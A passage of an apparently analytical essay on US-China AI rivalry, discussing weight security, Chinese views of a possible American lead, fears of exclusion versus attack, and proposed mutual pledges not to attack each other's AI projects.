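Neither Xiao nor the Fudan essay discusses how American companies protect their weights, and the reported government threat concerns distillation. This silence is only weak evidence that China doesn't mind better weight security, because a government can complain in public about losing access to chips or online services it used to buy, but it can hardly complain that another country's files have become harder to steal. If Chinese military planners were worried, they would probably say so only in private.

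Mazarr offers indirect evidence about official thinking. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, think the use of AI matters as much as the quality of the best model, and see long-term advantages in open models. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger of a sudden American breakthrough as American analysts are. Both could be right, since an analyst can take a danger seriously without expecting it soon.

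A country that fears exclusion will build its own chips, publish its models to win foreign users, and retaliate through trade, while one that fears attack may sabotage the leader's data centres or put its forces on alert. Almost all the Chinese statements and actions described here reflect a fear of exclusion, but prolonged exclusion could lead China to fear attack as well. If the lead grew to the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, and American models were by then doing most AI research, Chinese leaders would have more reason to worry about what the United States might do with that lead.

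Mazarr proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States show restraint in using new capabilities. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.
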